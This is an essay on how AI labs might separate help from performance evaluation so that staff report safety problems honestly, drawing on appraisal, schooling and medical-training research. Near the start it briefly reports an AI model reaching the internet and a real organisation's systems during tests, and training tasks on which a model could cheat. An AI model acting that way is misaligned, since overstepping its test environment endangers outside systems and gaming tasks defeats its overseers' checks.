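# Separating Help from Evaluation to Get Honest Safety Reporting in AI Labs

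## Why people keep safety problems to themselves, and what separation could change

Separating help from evaluation means that the people who hear about a safety problem and help to solve it have no say in the reporter's pay, promotion or discipline. Aviation, railways and hospitals have tried versions of this. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also depend on staff to say when something has gone wrong. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of the idea inside an AI lab, so the case for it has to come from research on why people stay silent at work and from the experience of other industries.

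Take an engineer at a lab who tests a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. A week after handing in the results, the engineer notices that the test machine had a working connection to the internet, when everyone had assumed it had none. Some of the results may be worthless, and the model may have touched real systems. The obvious person to go to is the engineer's manager, who knows the set-up and can free the time to run the test again. The manager also writes the engineer's performance review. (Labs call such tests "evaluations". The evaluation that worries the engineer is of the other sort: a judgment of a person that feeds pay, promotion, discipline, licensing or dismissal.)

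Flaws like this one do occur. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got onto the internet and into a real organisation's systems. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the test environments had known that the connection was open. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults ranging from misconfiguration to tasks on which a model could cheat, and had asked their owners to test and fix them. Neither account suggests that anyone hid a fault. But an environment with such a fault usually has an owner, and how early the lab hears of the fault depends partly on what the owner expects to happen after reporting it.

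### Mistakes, hazards and disagreements

The engineer could have three things to tell the manager. The first is the engineer's own mistake of running the test without checking the connection. There may also be a hazard, if the whole team copies a set-up script that leaves the connection open, and a disagreement, if the manager has decided to publish the results anyway.

Admitting a mistake leaves a person the most exposed of these, because the report is itself the kind of evidence an evaluator looks for. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, pointed out that people who admit an error or ask for help may look incompetent, and may lose standing with those who influence promotions, raises and project assignments. A hazard should be easier to mention, especially when it has led only to a close call, an event that could have caused harm but did not. World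 Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, which Wangler, Fujikawa and colleagues (2011) adapted for chiropractors in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, state that someone who reports a close call runs no risk of blame and may deserve praise. That seems optimistic when the hazard is a colleague's or manager's work. A promise of forgiveness doesn't help someone who disagrees with a decision, because there is no error to forgive. The person wants an answer to their argument, and everyone in the meeting may already know who made it.

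*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), the best-known interview study of the subject, mainly covers hazards and disagreements. It draws on interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they thought important. The topic they most often avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior (37.5%); 35% named problems with how the organisation worked and 22.5% a disagreement with its policies or decisions. Asked why they had kept quiet, 30% mentioned being labelled, for example as a "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to a relationship, 25% the futility of speaking up and 22.5% retaliation, meaning bad treatment for raising a concern. Those shares are twelve, eleven, ten and nine people, so the order means little. One consultant said the question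 was less about promotion than "will I become an outcast in the family?" The interviews show that fear of formal punishment was one worry among several.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese infectious-disease hospital about their own needle injuries and splashes. Of the 232 who had left at least one unreported, 44.8% strongly feared blame and 42.2% strongly feared an effect on their appraisal, contract or promotion. Only about a fifth had thought the risk negligible. Half the nurses in that hospital had no permanent contract, which may explain why evaluation mattered so much. But when the nurses had to pick a single main reason, they most often chose (13.8%) that the reporting process was too long or complicated, a problem that separating help from evaluation would not fix.

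A rival remedy is to change the manager's team so that nobody needs a way round the manager. Edmondson says such a team has psychological safety, a shared belief that the team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning that speaking up will not bring punishment or mockery. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that those with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors. Her study and the nurses' survey show associations, so neither can establish that psychological safety caused the openness. They do show that people under the same formal rules expect quite different reactions when they speak up, as Edmondson had already seen among hospital teams.

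### Four kinds of separation

A separation is any rule or structure that keeps what people say when they seek help from being used to judge them later. A lab can separate four things, and each separation removes a different fear.

Separation of identity means the employer does not learn the reporter's name. This removes the fear of being labeled and of damaging relationships, which a promise about pay cannot do. The recipient of a confidential report knows the name but withholds it; with an anonymous report, even the recipient does not know. CIRAS, the confidential reporting service for Britain's railways, refuses anonymous reports because its analysts want to ask follow-up questions and pass on the company's reply. Withholding a name works only if several people could have written the report; if only one engineer ran the test, the employer can identify that engineer from the details.

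Under separation of use, the manager may know who reported a problem, but the report cannot count against that person. The strong form is immunity, a promise not to punish a reported error within stated limits. A promise not to retaliate, like those in AI labs' policies, can be narrower, since it may protect the act of reporting but leave the mistake itself open to punishment. Either promise addresses the fear of a bad appraisal or a lost contract, but neither makes a manager forget the report. "Managers would take mental notes," a chemist told Milliken and colleagues. Their interviewees also described a slower route to the same harm, in which someone who is labeled negatively loses trust, then cooperation, then the ability to do the job well, and finally the promotion. A manager could therefore keep every promise and still end up writing a poor review. Separation of use also means the employer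 gives up information it might fairly want about an engineer who is repeatedly careless.

Suppose instead that the engineer can take the problem to a specialist in another team who repairs broken tests and writes nobody's review. This is separation of person, meaning that the helper is not the judge. If the specialist keeps the conversation private, the engineer does not have to fear that asking will lower the judge's opinion, and the judge has nothing to forget. *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (World Health Organization, 2020) reproduces a comparison in which an operationally independent group is supposed to run the reporting system in other high-risk industries, whereas hospital staff commonly report to their direct supervisors.

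Organisational separation goes furthest, because an outside body receives the report, as NASA does for close calls on some US railroads. This removes the suspicion that insiders will break their word once a report embarrasses the company. However, an outsider cannot give the engineer a week to rerun the test, and a lab has secrets it would hesitate to share outside the company.

WHO's list of features of a successful reporting system includes "non-punitive", "confidential" and "independent", which correspond roughly to use, identity and some mixture of person and organisation. Real schemes usually combine several of the four. None of them by itself addresses futility, the belief that reporting will change nothing.

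### A model of the decision

A simple piece of arithmetic shows why futility can undo the rest. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a person reports when

benefit × chance of action > cost × chance that the report is used against them.

Suppose an engineer values a repaired test at 10 and sees a 0.3 chance that a report will lead to the repair, for an expected benefit of 3. The engineer counts a damaged career as a loss of 40 and sees a 0.1 chance of it, for an expected loss of 4, and so stays silent. If the lab sets up a separate channel that lowers the chance of career damage to 0.02, the expected loss falls to 0.8 and the engineer reports. But if the people who run the channel have no authority over the testing schedule, the chance of repair might fall to 0.05. The expected benefit is then only 0.5, and the engineer stays silent again. With these figures, the channel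 works only while the chance of repair stays above 0.08.

A measure that makes reporting safer can also make the problem less likely to be fixed. Removing names and identifying details from a report protects the reporter but makes the report harder to act on. Sending it outside keeps it from the judge, who may be the person best placed to fix the problem. The calculation also depends on the kind of report. If the harm to the reporter from admitting a serious mistake is 200 instead of 40, then even a 0.02 chance of that harm makes the right-hand side 4, and no one will confess through the channel even if many people use it to report hazards.

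Some of the evidence fits the model. Among the nurses who had under-reported, 57.3% said an assurance about appraisal would help, and 55.2% wanted feedback on what came of a report. The benefit also seems to matter, since nurses who had reported everything were more likely than the others to have had their latest exposure from a patient with a known infection (30.6% against 17.7%). Edmondson's results fit less well. She expected people to reveal errors when they did not fear rejection and also believed the team could use the information. But once she controlled for psychological safety, belief in the team's ability no longer predicted learning behaviour. That belief differs slightly from the model's chance of action, which depends on whoever holds the budget, but the result is a reason not to treat the two sides of the inequality as equally well supported.

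Milliken and colleagues also compared the choice to a calculation of expected utility, but noted that frightened people recall frightening examples and so overrate the danger. The probabilities in the calculation are therefore beliefs, and a lab that changes its rules without changing those beliefs won't change what people choose. Such beliefs can be hard to change. Tang and colleagues collected no direct identifiers in their questionnaire, yet about a third of the nurses who filled it in were only slightly or not at all confident that it was anonymous.

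### Counting reports

Reports can rise because people report a larger share of problems or because there are more problems. Suppose a lab opens a separate channel and reports rise from 20 a year to 40. If the lab had 100 problems in both years, its capture rate, the share of independently counted problems that were also reported, has risen from 20% to 40%. If the number of problems has grown from 100 to 200, the capture rate is still 20% and the lab has become more dangerous. Reports can also stay level while safety and reporting both improve. The nurses recalled 747 exposures and had reported 374 of them, a capture rate of 50.1%. If the hospital had halved its exposures and the nurses had reported every one, it would still have logged about 374.

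An independent count is therefore indispensable, but it is usually hard to get. WHO estimates that hospital reporting systems detect 7 to 15% of adverse events, and warns against using incident reports to measure safety performance. Tang and colleagues took both of their figures from the same nurses' memories. The capture rate also depends heavily on which count is used as the denominator. They cite a Cochrane review in which official registers showed between 43 and 203 sharps injuries per 1,000 workers a year, while questionnaires showed 1,800 to 7,000.

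AI labs have an advantage here, because their models leave transcripts. Anthropic's search of its test runs counted incidents independently, without relying on anyone's courage to report them. The July review was incomplete. It listed three incidents, and by September Anthropic was describing four. A wider scan, with 9.2 million transcripts in its second stage, found the same four and no others as serious. Any reporting channel is also limited to problems that people have noticed, and in these incidents neither the lab nor its partner knew that the connection was open.

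Transcripts are much less useful for explaining why a problem happened. WHO's guidance notes that flight data will record that a plane broke its altitude limit, but the explanation often has to come from the crew, through a confidential report. The value of such reports depends on their candour as well as their number. Candour is how much detail they hold and whether the reporter admits to a part in what happened. "The test machine had internet access" and "I copied the old script, saw the warning and ignored it because the results were due on Friday" each count as one report, but a lab could learn only from the second that its deadlines are leading people to ignore warnings. The number of reports can also rise without any gain in candour if staff file trivial ones to be on the safe side. WHO mentions a large English hospital with 30,000 reports a year and cautions that at such volumes there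 may not be the time or expertise to analyse them. To measure candour, someone has to read the reports and note how many describe the writer's own actions, and how many writers will answer a follow-up question.

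## Appraisal interviews at General Electric and the later tests

Most large companies hold performance appraisal interviews every year or so, in which a manager is supposed both to help an employee improve and to judge them. Since the 1960s, researchers have used these interviews to study whether help and evaluation interfere with each other. The best-known work took place at the American manufacturer General Electric (GE). In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal*, Meyer, Kay and French (1965) complained that almost everybody wrote about appraisal but "nobody has done any real scientific testing of it".

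### What criticism did at GE

Meyer ran a small group of psychologists inside GE when head office wanted every department to appraise at least its salaried staff. In *Autobiographical Sketch*, he recalled that the appraisal programmes often seemed to do more harm than good to motivation, satisfaction and turnover. The most conscientious supervisors, he wrote, gave different people different ratings and pointed out what each needed to work on, and they were much more likely to upset their staff than supervisors who hurried through the form and rated everyone very high.

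To find out why, the group observed the interviews. Williams (1970) summarised the results in a British master's thesis, *The Significance of Performance Appraisal in Improving Managerial Effectiveness*. Most subordinates reacted defensively to criticism, and it made their later performance worse. Praise had little effect either way. Repeated criticism did the most damage to people with low self-esteem. Employees' high opinions of their own work help to explain the defensiveness. Of 92 who went through an appraisal, only two thought their performance was below average. If the 92 were typical of their colleagues, an accurate rating would have disappointed about forty of them. Wanting to improve may not make criticism much easier to accept. In a study of more than 200 university staff, described in *Researcher builds a better job performance review* (2014), even people who were keen to learn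 disliked a negative review.

Meyer and his co-authors concluded that one manager should not coach and judge in the same interview. Justifying a pay rise in writing conflicts with motivating the employee to do better. A manager defending a small rise has to dwell on the employee's faults, which gives the employee a reason to dispute them instead of working out how to fix them. Williams added that once the pay rise comes up, a disappointed employee is more likely to be "listening to himself" than to the manager.

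Meyer's group recommended discussing improvement and pay in two conversations at different times. This separation is weak because the same manager holds both. An engineer who admits in March to having rushed a test is still talking to the person who will decide the engineer's pay in June. It is also hard to tell how much the separation itself contributed. Meyer's group found that short-term goals with frequent progress reviews improved performance far more than traditional appraisal did, and more than goals set once a year. A department that followed all of this advice would have changed how often people talked and what they talked about, as well as discussing pay separately, so any improvement could have come from the goals.

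### Whether employees want pay kept out of it

GE commissioned another study in 1979. *An Appraisal of Performance Appraisal* (Resnick and Mohrman, 1981) reported on over 2,000 questionnaires from managers and their subordinates at nine sites. By then, personnel procedures required managers to discuss pay and performance separately. Many managers agreed with this rule, with 30% saying that appraisal should not be used to communicate pay decisions at all. Among subordinates, however, 68% wanted appraisal used "to a great extent" for that purpose, and 87% wanted at least some discussion of pay. When asked in an open question what they liked least about appraisal, subordinates most often complained that it had no tie to salary (52%, averaged across sites).

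Appraisals can affect pay even when nobody mentions it, so employees have good reason to want to know where they stand. Cappelli and Conyon (2018), in *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, studied one American firm's records from 2001 to 2007 and found that appraisal scores were related to bonuses, promotions, demotions and dismissals. At GE, 56% of subordinates thought that many people in their organisation did not clearly understand how the company used appraisal data. Subordinates were also more inclined than their managers to think that the salary decision had come first and shaped the appraisal, rating this 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with the managers' 2.0. Employees who believe this won't be more candid in an appraisal meeting just because pay is left off the agenda.

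Prince and Lawler, two members of the GE research team, tested the 1965 advice more directly. *The Impact of Discussing Salary Action in the Performance Appraisal Meeting* (1982) used pairs of supervisors and subordinates to compare appraisals that included a discussion of pay with appraisals that did not. They looked at how much the subordinate took part, whether the two planned future work, and how useful and satisfying the meeting was. They returned to the question in 1986 with *Does salary discussion hurt the developmental performance appraisal?* According to Resnick and Mohrman, Prince and Lawler tentatively concluded in favour of discussing pay. Explaining a pay decision can force a manager to be specific, which gives the subordinate something to respond to, and the size of the rise shows what the company really values.

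This was the opposite of what the earlier GE work would predict, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Resnick and Mohrman acknowledged that their research did not directly address what would happen if the company changed its system. Managers who talk openly about pay may simply be more open in general. The report recommended a compromise of separate meetings for appraisal, pay and career planning, with the links between them made plain and pay mentioned briefly in the appraisal. But it also warns that leaving pay out can "contaminate the discussion of performance", so its writers seem to have been undecided.

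### Managers soften ratings that count

The manager's candour is at stake in an appraisal too, and here the evidence for separation is better. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments with 57,775 ratings or raters in total. In each experiment, some raters believed that their ratings would serve an administrative purpose, such as pay or promotion, and others that the ratings were only for research or for the employee's development. The measure of the difference is

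d = (average administrative rating − average research rating) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings.

The average d was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. Noise in performance ratings makes the difference look smaller than it is, so the researchers divided d by the square root of the ratings' reliability. They assumed a reliability of 0.60, a figure from earlier work, which gives 0.25 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.32. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone whose private rating would be average gets a rating higher than about 63% of private ratings when pay or promotion depends on it.

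The effect was larger where the stakes were real: 0.41 in field studies against 0.09 in laboratories, and 0.50 when the raters worked in organisations against 0.22 when they were students. These subgroups are small, with only six laboratory studies, for instance. Jawahar and Williams estimated that true effects could range from −0.46 to 1.11 across settings, so administrative ratings may be harsher in some places. Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, one of them a study of naval appraisals with 34,504 ratings or raters, so Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally. Weighting by sample size would have raised the uncorrected average from 0.25 to 0.40.

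The raters may have been lenient partly because honest ratings can bring the rater trouble, as they did for Meyer's conscientious supervisors. For an AI lab, the result suggests that a colleague who reviews someone's test design will write a franker note if it cannot affect that person's bonus. It does not show that people would be franker about their own mistakes, because the consequences in these experiments fell mainly on the person being rated, while an engineer who admits an error worries about the consequences for himself or herself.

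In the subgroup where people rated someone above them, which looks closer to the case of an engineer reporting a manager, the purpose of the rating made little difference (0.09, against 0.40 when people rated someone below them). But 14 of the 22 studies used student raters, and several had students rate their instructors and varied what would happen to the instructor as a result. These studies provide little evidence about what employees will say when the boss may retaliate.

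### When someone else does the judging

A manager will remember what an employee admitted in a coaching talk even if the pay meeting comes months later, and impressions of a person affect how others treat that person's good work. Latham and Mann (2006), in *Advances in the Science of Performance Appraisal*, describe a study by Johnson and colleagues in which helpful people with a bad reputation received fewer rewards than equally helpful people with a good one. If someone other than the coach did the evaluation, an admission might not reduce an employee's rewards in the same way.

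Boswell and Boudreau tested that arrangement in *Separating the Multiple Uses of Performance Appraisal* (1998) and published the study in a journal in 2002. In one group, immediate supervisors stopped evaluating and disciplining employees and were to act as coaches or mentors, while the supervisor one level up took over the evaluating. A comparison group carried on as before. The change made no difference to employees' attitudes, and those with a separate coach said they were *less* likely than the comparison group to use development tools in future.

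Of the appraisal studies here, this one is closest to the proposal for AI labs, and its result went against the proposal. A coach with no say over pay or promotion may have less to offer, which would be the problem of a powerless helper described by the reporting model in the previous section. Employees may also have concluded that development no longer mattered much once their own supervisor had stopped judging it. Or they may not have believed in the separation, since a supervisor one level up usually has to ask the immediate supervisor how someone is doing. The study does not show which explanation is right, and it measured what people said they intended to do rather than what they did. Still, it is some evidence against expecting people to seek out a helper merely because the helper writes no reviews.

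Evaluation may also do some good. In *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals*, Stephan and Dorfman (1989) gave people either administrative or developmental feedback on a task. Administrative feedback improved their accuracy but not their speed, and developmental feedback did the reverse. This was one experiment on one kind of task, but a lab that wants careful safety tests has some reason to value the gain in accuracy.

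### Why the argument died down

In 2006, Latham and Mann wrote that the "perennial debate" over whether to hold development and evaluation at different times had subsided. It subsided because researchers had turned from the annual interview to ongoing performance management, in which managers coach all year as part of their job, and not because a decisive experiment had settled it. If a manager coaches every week, there is no single developmental interview to separate from the pay meeting. GE eventually moved in this direction too. IMD's *Performance development at GE* describes a system with instant feedback, upward feedback and no employee ratings.

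Continuous coaching, though, makes the old problem worse for someone with a mistake to admit. A manager who talks to an engineer every week hears about far more of the engineer's difficulties than one who holds one interview a year, and in most companies that manager still has a say in the engineer's pay. Removing ratings doesn't change this unless the company also stops using the manager's opinion to decide raises.

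Frequent contact may also help by building trust. Fletcher's 1986 review, *The Effects of Performance Review in Appraisal*, concluded that whether criticism does any good depends partly on how much of it there is, how much the subordinate takes part, and how the subordinate and manager get along. In the 1979 GE survey, subordinates who described their workplace as trusting and open also reported learning more from their appraisals. This resembles Edmondson's finding about psychological safety and has the same weakness, since people who get on well with their manager may rate everything highly.

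People also respond differently to a helpful manager. *Different relationships between perceptions of developmental performance appraisal and work performance*, a survey of 434 employees, found that those who saw their appraisal as developmental reported better work if they had a weak preference for autonomy, but worse work if they had a strong one. Many AI researchers probably have a strong preference for autonomy. The survey measured employees only once and relied on their own accounts of their work, so it justifies only caution about assuming that researchers will welcome a coach.

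### Receiving bad news and volunteering it

These studies measured satisfaction, leniency, performance and intentions to use development tools, but not whether employees disclosed safety problems. This matters because in an appraisal the manager usually raises a weakness they have already seen, while an engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet can hide the mistake from the manager by saying nothing. The defensiveness at GE shows how people react to criticism, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would report their own mistakes unprompted.

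The 1979 survey came closest, with its questions about speaking up to managers. Managers wanted more feedback on their own performance than subordinates were willing to give. Resnick and Mohrman thought the reason might be fear of reprisal or defensiveness about giving feedback at all. Sixty-one percent of subordinates agreed that an employee has more to lose than to gain by appealing an appraisal, compared with 39% of managers. Forty-five percent of subordinates said there was no formal way to appeal, while 71% of managers said there was one. These answers fit the idea that people keep quiet around those who evaluate them, and they suggest that managers underestimate how risky speaking up looks to subordinates. But the survey did not compare people who had a separate helper with people who had none.

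An appraisal study could have made that comparison with little extra work. Meyer's group was already observing interviews, and an observer who records criticisms and defensive replies can also record each mistake the employee raises before the manager does. Comparing the number of such mistakes in interviews with and without a pay decision would have shown whether separating pay decisions from the interview makes people more willing to admit errors.

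## Feedback and grading in schools and medical training

Education researchers have come closer than appraisal researchers to the comparison that Meyer's group never made, by giving people the same help with and without a judgment attached and measuring the difference. They call feedback formative when it serves only to help someone improve, and an assessment summative when it counts towards a grade, a licence or a career decision. A supervisor's note on how a student examined a patient can serve both purposes if it helps the student that afternoon and then goes, months later, to the committee that decides whether the student passes. Ryan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose?*, call this "dual purposing" and note that education scholars have historically advised against it.

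### Comments with and without a grade

Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, randomly assigned 12 classes of Israeli fifth- and sixth-graders to receive comments on their work, grades, or both. The pupils made words from a set of letters and did a second task that called for original ideas. Two days later they got their work back with the feedback and did new tasks, expecting the same kind of feedback again. Three hours later they got the second batch back and did a last set, which they knew nobody would mark. Each comment was one sentence that praised something the child had done and suggested something to try, such as finding longer words. The grades ranged from 40 to 99 and showed pupils how they compared with their classmates. Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter.

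Average scores on the word task changed as follows between the first session, before any feedback, and the last:

| Feedback | Stronger pupils | Weaker pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 18.8 → 24.3 | 10.1 → 13.5 |
| Grades | 19.6 → 16.5 | 9.9 → 8.6 |
| Grades and comments | 19.6 → 11.8 | 9.6 → 5.8 |

Pupils who got both a grade and a comment did worst, though many teachers think a friendly comment makes up for a bad grade. On the ideas task they did about as badly as those who got only grades. The grade seems to have distracted pupils from the advice. When Butler asked pupils to recall their feedback, almost all who had received a grade remembered it, but only 45% of those who got both could recall any part of the comment. Among pupils who got only comments, more than 90% of those told to find more long words did so, as did about a quarter of those told to find more short ones. Among pupils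 who also got a grade, the figures were 35% and 25%, so what the comment said made little difference.

Stronger pupils who got only grades were an exception. As long as they expected another grade, they stayed interested and did as well on the word task as those who got comments. Their interest fell once the grading stopped. Evaluation may therefore keep able people working hard while it lasts, which counts in its favour at a company full of former top students.

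The differences are large, but Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback and then analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. With four classes per group, one unusual class could have shifted an average considerably. Two earlier experiments make a fluke less likely, because comments worked better than grades in both. Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, used 261 pupils. Butler's *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987) used 200 and added a group that received only praise. The psychologists Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, complained that Butler had misrepresented their theory of motivation in the 1987 paper and disagreed with her about why comments worked better, but they called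 the data very interesting.

Feedback can also do harm without a grade. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 comparisons with 23,663 observations. On average feedback improved performance by 0.41 of a standard deviation, but in over a third of the comparisons it made performance worse. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well as it shifts attention from the task to the self. This fits Butler's results, since a grade that ranks a child against the class is mostly about the child. It also means a helper with no say in anyone's pay can still do damage by making the conversation about the person.

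Like the appraisal studies, these experiments provide little evidence about whether people volunteer their mistakes, because the experimenters already had the pupils' work. Medical training provides more evidence.

### Trainees and "low-stakes" assessments

Doctors in training regularly have to choose between admitting they don't know something and bluffing, often in front of the people who will assess them. An intern quoted in *Uncovering the ecology of clinical education* avoided asking certain questions around more senior trainees, but was less afraid of asking other interns "a stupid question". According to *Physiotherapy students' perceptions of the dual role of the clinical educator*, students whose clinical teacher both mentored and assessed them said this harmed their learning, and they began performing in whatever way their assessor preferred.

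Fear of a bad assessment is only one reason supervisees withhold information. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*, a synthesis of interview studies, describes some who kept quiet about things that might harm their careers and others who admired their supervisor and did not want to spoil a good impression. Removing the supervisor's power to grade would not help the second group, who might find it easier to talk to someone whose opinion mattered less to them.

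Many medical schools have tried to lower the stakes of each assessment while leaving the same people in charge. In programmatic assessment, no student can pass or fail on the basis of a single observation or test, as *On the issue of costs in programmatic assessment* explains. Each one produces feedback, a mentor helps the student use it, and a committee later makes the big decisions from the accumulated record.

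For *Stakes in the eye of the beholder* (2018), Schut, Driessen and colleagues interviewed 26 learners in five such programmes in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The learners often experienced the supposedly low-stakes assessments as high-stakes. How threatening an assessment felt depended mainly on how much control they thought they had, for example whether they could choose what evidence to collect or improve on a poor result. *Understanding the influence of teacher–learner relationships on learners' assessment perception* (Schut, van Tartwijk and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the same interviews to examine the teachers' role. Warm teachers helped, especially if they were not domineering. But learners with a supportive teacher still felt that "at the end of the day" the teacher's decision was the one that counted. One student could dismiss criticism from a resident but not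 from a professor.

The learners had good reason to see it this way. Each observation counts for little by itself, but the committee bases its decision on all of them together, and students can't know in advance which will stand out. A lab creates the same problem when it tells engineers that a weekly check-in "isn't part of your review" and then asks the manager who ran the check-ins to write the review. Ryan and colleagues suggest dropping such labels and telling people exactly how, when and why each piece of information will be used.

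### Coaches without a vote

Medical schools have also tried assigning coaching and assessment to different people. In most of their coaching programmes, according to *You can have both*, the coach does not formally assess students. *Fostering Lifelong Learning* (Gruss, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the longest-running programmes, at Vanderbilt University's medical school in Tennessee. Each student gets a coach on arrival, ideally keeps the same one until graduation, and meets them about five times a year. Coaches can read the student's whole record, but they do not grade the student or take part in decisions about promotion to the next stage. Gruss and colleagues call this separation vital to the coaching relationship.

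However, coach and student also write a summary of the student's performance, and the promotion committee can read it if needed. Vanderbilt has given coaching and promotion decisions to different people, but what comes out of coaching can still be used in those decisions. A student thinking of admitting a mistake has to wonder whether it will end up in the summary. The committee may rarely read the summary, but the students in Schut's interviews would probably assume that it does.

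An emergency medicine residency in the American Midwest replaced its mentors with coaches in 2023. Mand, Jewell and colleagues (2025), in *Resident Perspectives on the Coaching Approach*, held focus groups with 25 of its 39 residents at the end of the first year. Some residents described the conversations as "protected and safe". One trusted their own coach completely but said they might not share personal things with a different one, because of "potential professional consequence". The coaches and the people running the focus groups came from the residency's own department, where most of the coaches held teaching posts, so residents with stronger doubts may have kept them to themselves.

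More surprisingly, many residents wanted less distance from their coaches. They thought a coach who had worked alongside them in the emergency department understood their feedback better and had earned the right to comment on it. One resident did not want advice from "a faceless person I've never worked with". This may help explain why Boswell and Boudreau found that employees with a separate coach were less inclined to use development tools. Someone who has no part in judging the work may also know too little about it. A lab could address this by choosing helpers who run tests themselves and keeping them out of the reviews, though that could be hard to arrange in a small team.

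Ryan and colleagues raise a more serious objection. If feedback never reaches the people who decide on students' progress, students or supervisors in a programme with little trust could use it to hide real dangers to patients. A coach who sees the same dangerous habit several times has to choose between betraying the student and leaving patients at risk. Having a separate system also suggests to students that the official one will punish them for showing early mistakes. Ryan and colleagues would rather build one trusted system where resources are short, and they want the safety concerns that override confidentiality in any protected channel to be stated beforehand.

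*The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills* credits Michael Gordon with an older proposal in which front-line teachers give feedback and guidance, while a second system screens for trainees who fall below minimum competence and refers them to a professional standards committee. An AI lab could adopt a similar rule, under which a helper keeps an ordinary mistake private but must report something like a deliberate attempt to disable a safeguard. The rule would deter some confessions, but it would probably deter many more if the lab didn't state it until the first bad case.

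### The Bawa-Garba case

British doctors in training keep an e-portfolio, an online record where they write reflections on their cases, including their mistakes. It is meant for learning, but supervisors read it, and general practice trainees need it to qualify. In 2018 many doctors came to believe that a court had used one trainee's reflections to convict her.

Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011 after failures that included problems with the hospital's system for reporting test results. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the junior doctor who treated him, of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended sentence. A tribunal later suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. The High Court had her struck off in January 2018, but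 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

Bradshaw gives the most exact account of the evidence in *E-portfolios, reflections and the case of Dr Bawa-Garba* (March 2018). Bradshaw worked for the Medical Protection Society, which had represented Bawa-Garba, so the account is not neutral, but the prosecution barrister confirmed its central point, that the e-portfolio reflection was not put before the court or jury. BJGP Life's *Is reflective practice safe* states that expert witnesses could read it, while Bradshaw says that the papers sent to a defence expert did not include it. The tribunal panel saw some other personal reflections, which were used to show that Bawa-Garba had learned from the case. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, she had wanted the e-portfolio included in her defence at the trial.

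Notes on a conversation Bawa-Garba had after the death did reach the court. She had discussed what happened with Stephen O'Riordan, the consultant on duty that day. They talked in the hospital canteen, according to *The role of reflection in the post Bawa-Garba era* (2018), a Royal College of Physicians blog post by one of the sources for the original news story. O'Riordan became a prosecution witness and included his notes in his evidence. He also attached a training form about the incident, which Bawa-Garba had not signed. Neither side referred to the form in court, and the jury did not consider it.

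The popular version was therefore close to right about the danger, although it named the wrong document. A junior doctor had discussed a fatal case with a senior colleague, supposedly to learn from it, and the colleague's record of that discussion became part of the prosecution's evidence. This makes the case a poor test of whether an imagined breach does as much harm as a real one. Doctors also had other reasons for alarm, because a court had convicted a colleague who was working in a failing system, and the regulator had then gone to court for a harsher penalty.

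The law firm Capsticks reported a survey of GPs in *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba*. In that survey, 58% had also changed how they recorded their reflections, and 83% wanted a law to keep such notes from being used against doctors in court. BJGP Life cites a survey of 682 GPs, possibly the same one, in which over half had stopped or adapted their reflections for appraisal. Worried doctors may have been the most likely to respond.

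*Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios* reports interviews with seven GP trainees and four trainers in South Yorkshire between March and June 2018, when Bawa-Garba was still struck off. All seven trainees had become reluctant to write up mistakes and near misses. One said that the most useful reflections had been about avoidable errors, and "I won't do those anymore which is a shame". The sample is tiny, and the interviewer had brought up the case in six of the seven trainee interviews, but the caution was also coming from trainers, one of whom had begun advising trainees to record only minor or safe incidents.

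Doctors still wrote reflections after the case. In a later survey of trainees in hospital medicine, *Factors Affecting Engagement With Portfolio-Based Reflection Among Internal Medicine Trainees*, 81.5% had written reflections, and 80.8% of those trainees had written about a bad outcome for a patient. There is no figure from before the case for comparison, and a doctor can describe a bad outcome without admitting any part in it. A hospital that only counted portfolio entries could therefore have missed that doctors had become less candid.

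NHS England's *ROAN information sheet 12* told doctors that the common belief about the trial was inaccurate, and the GMC's *Disclosure of reflective notes* said that the regulator does not ask for reflective notes when it investigates a doctor. But the same guidance says that the law can require disclosure. The government had meanwhile asked Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law treats fatal medical errors. His review, published in June 2018, recommended removing the GMC's power to demand reflective material from doctors under investigation and its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. It did not recommend barring courts from seeing the notes. Pulse reported that the GMC urged ministers to consider legal protection for them.

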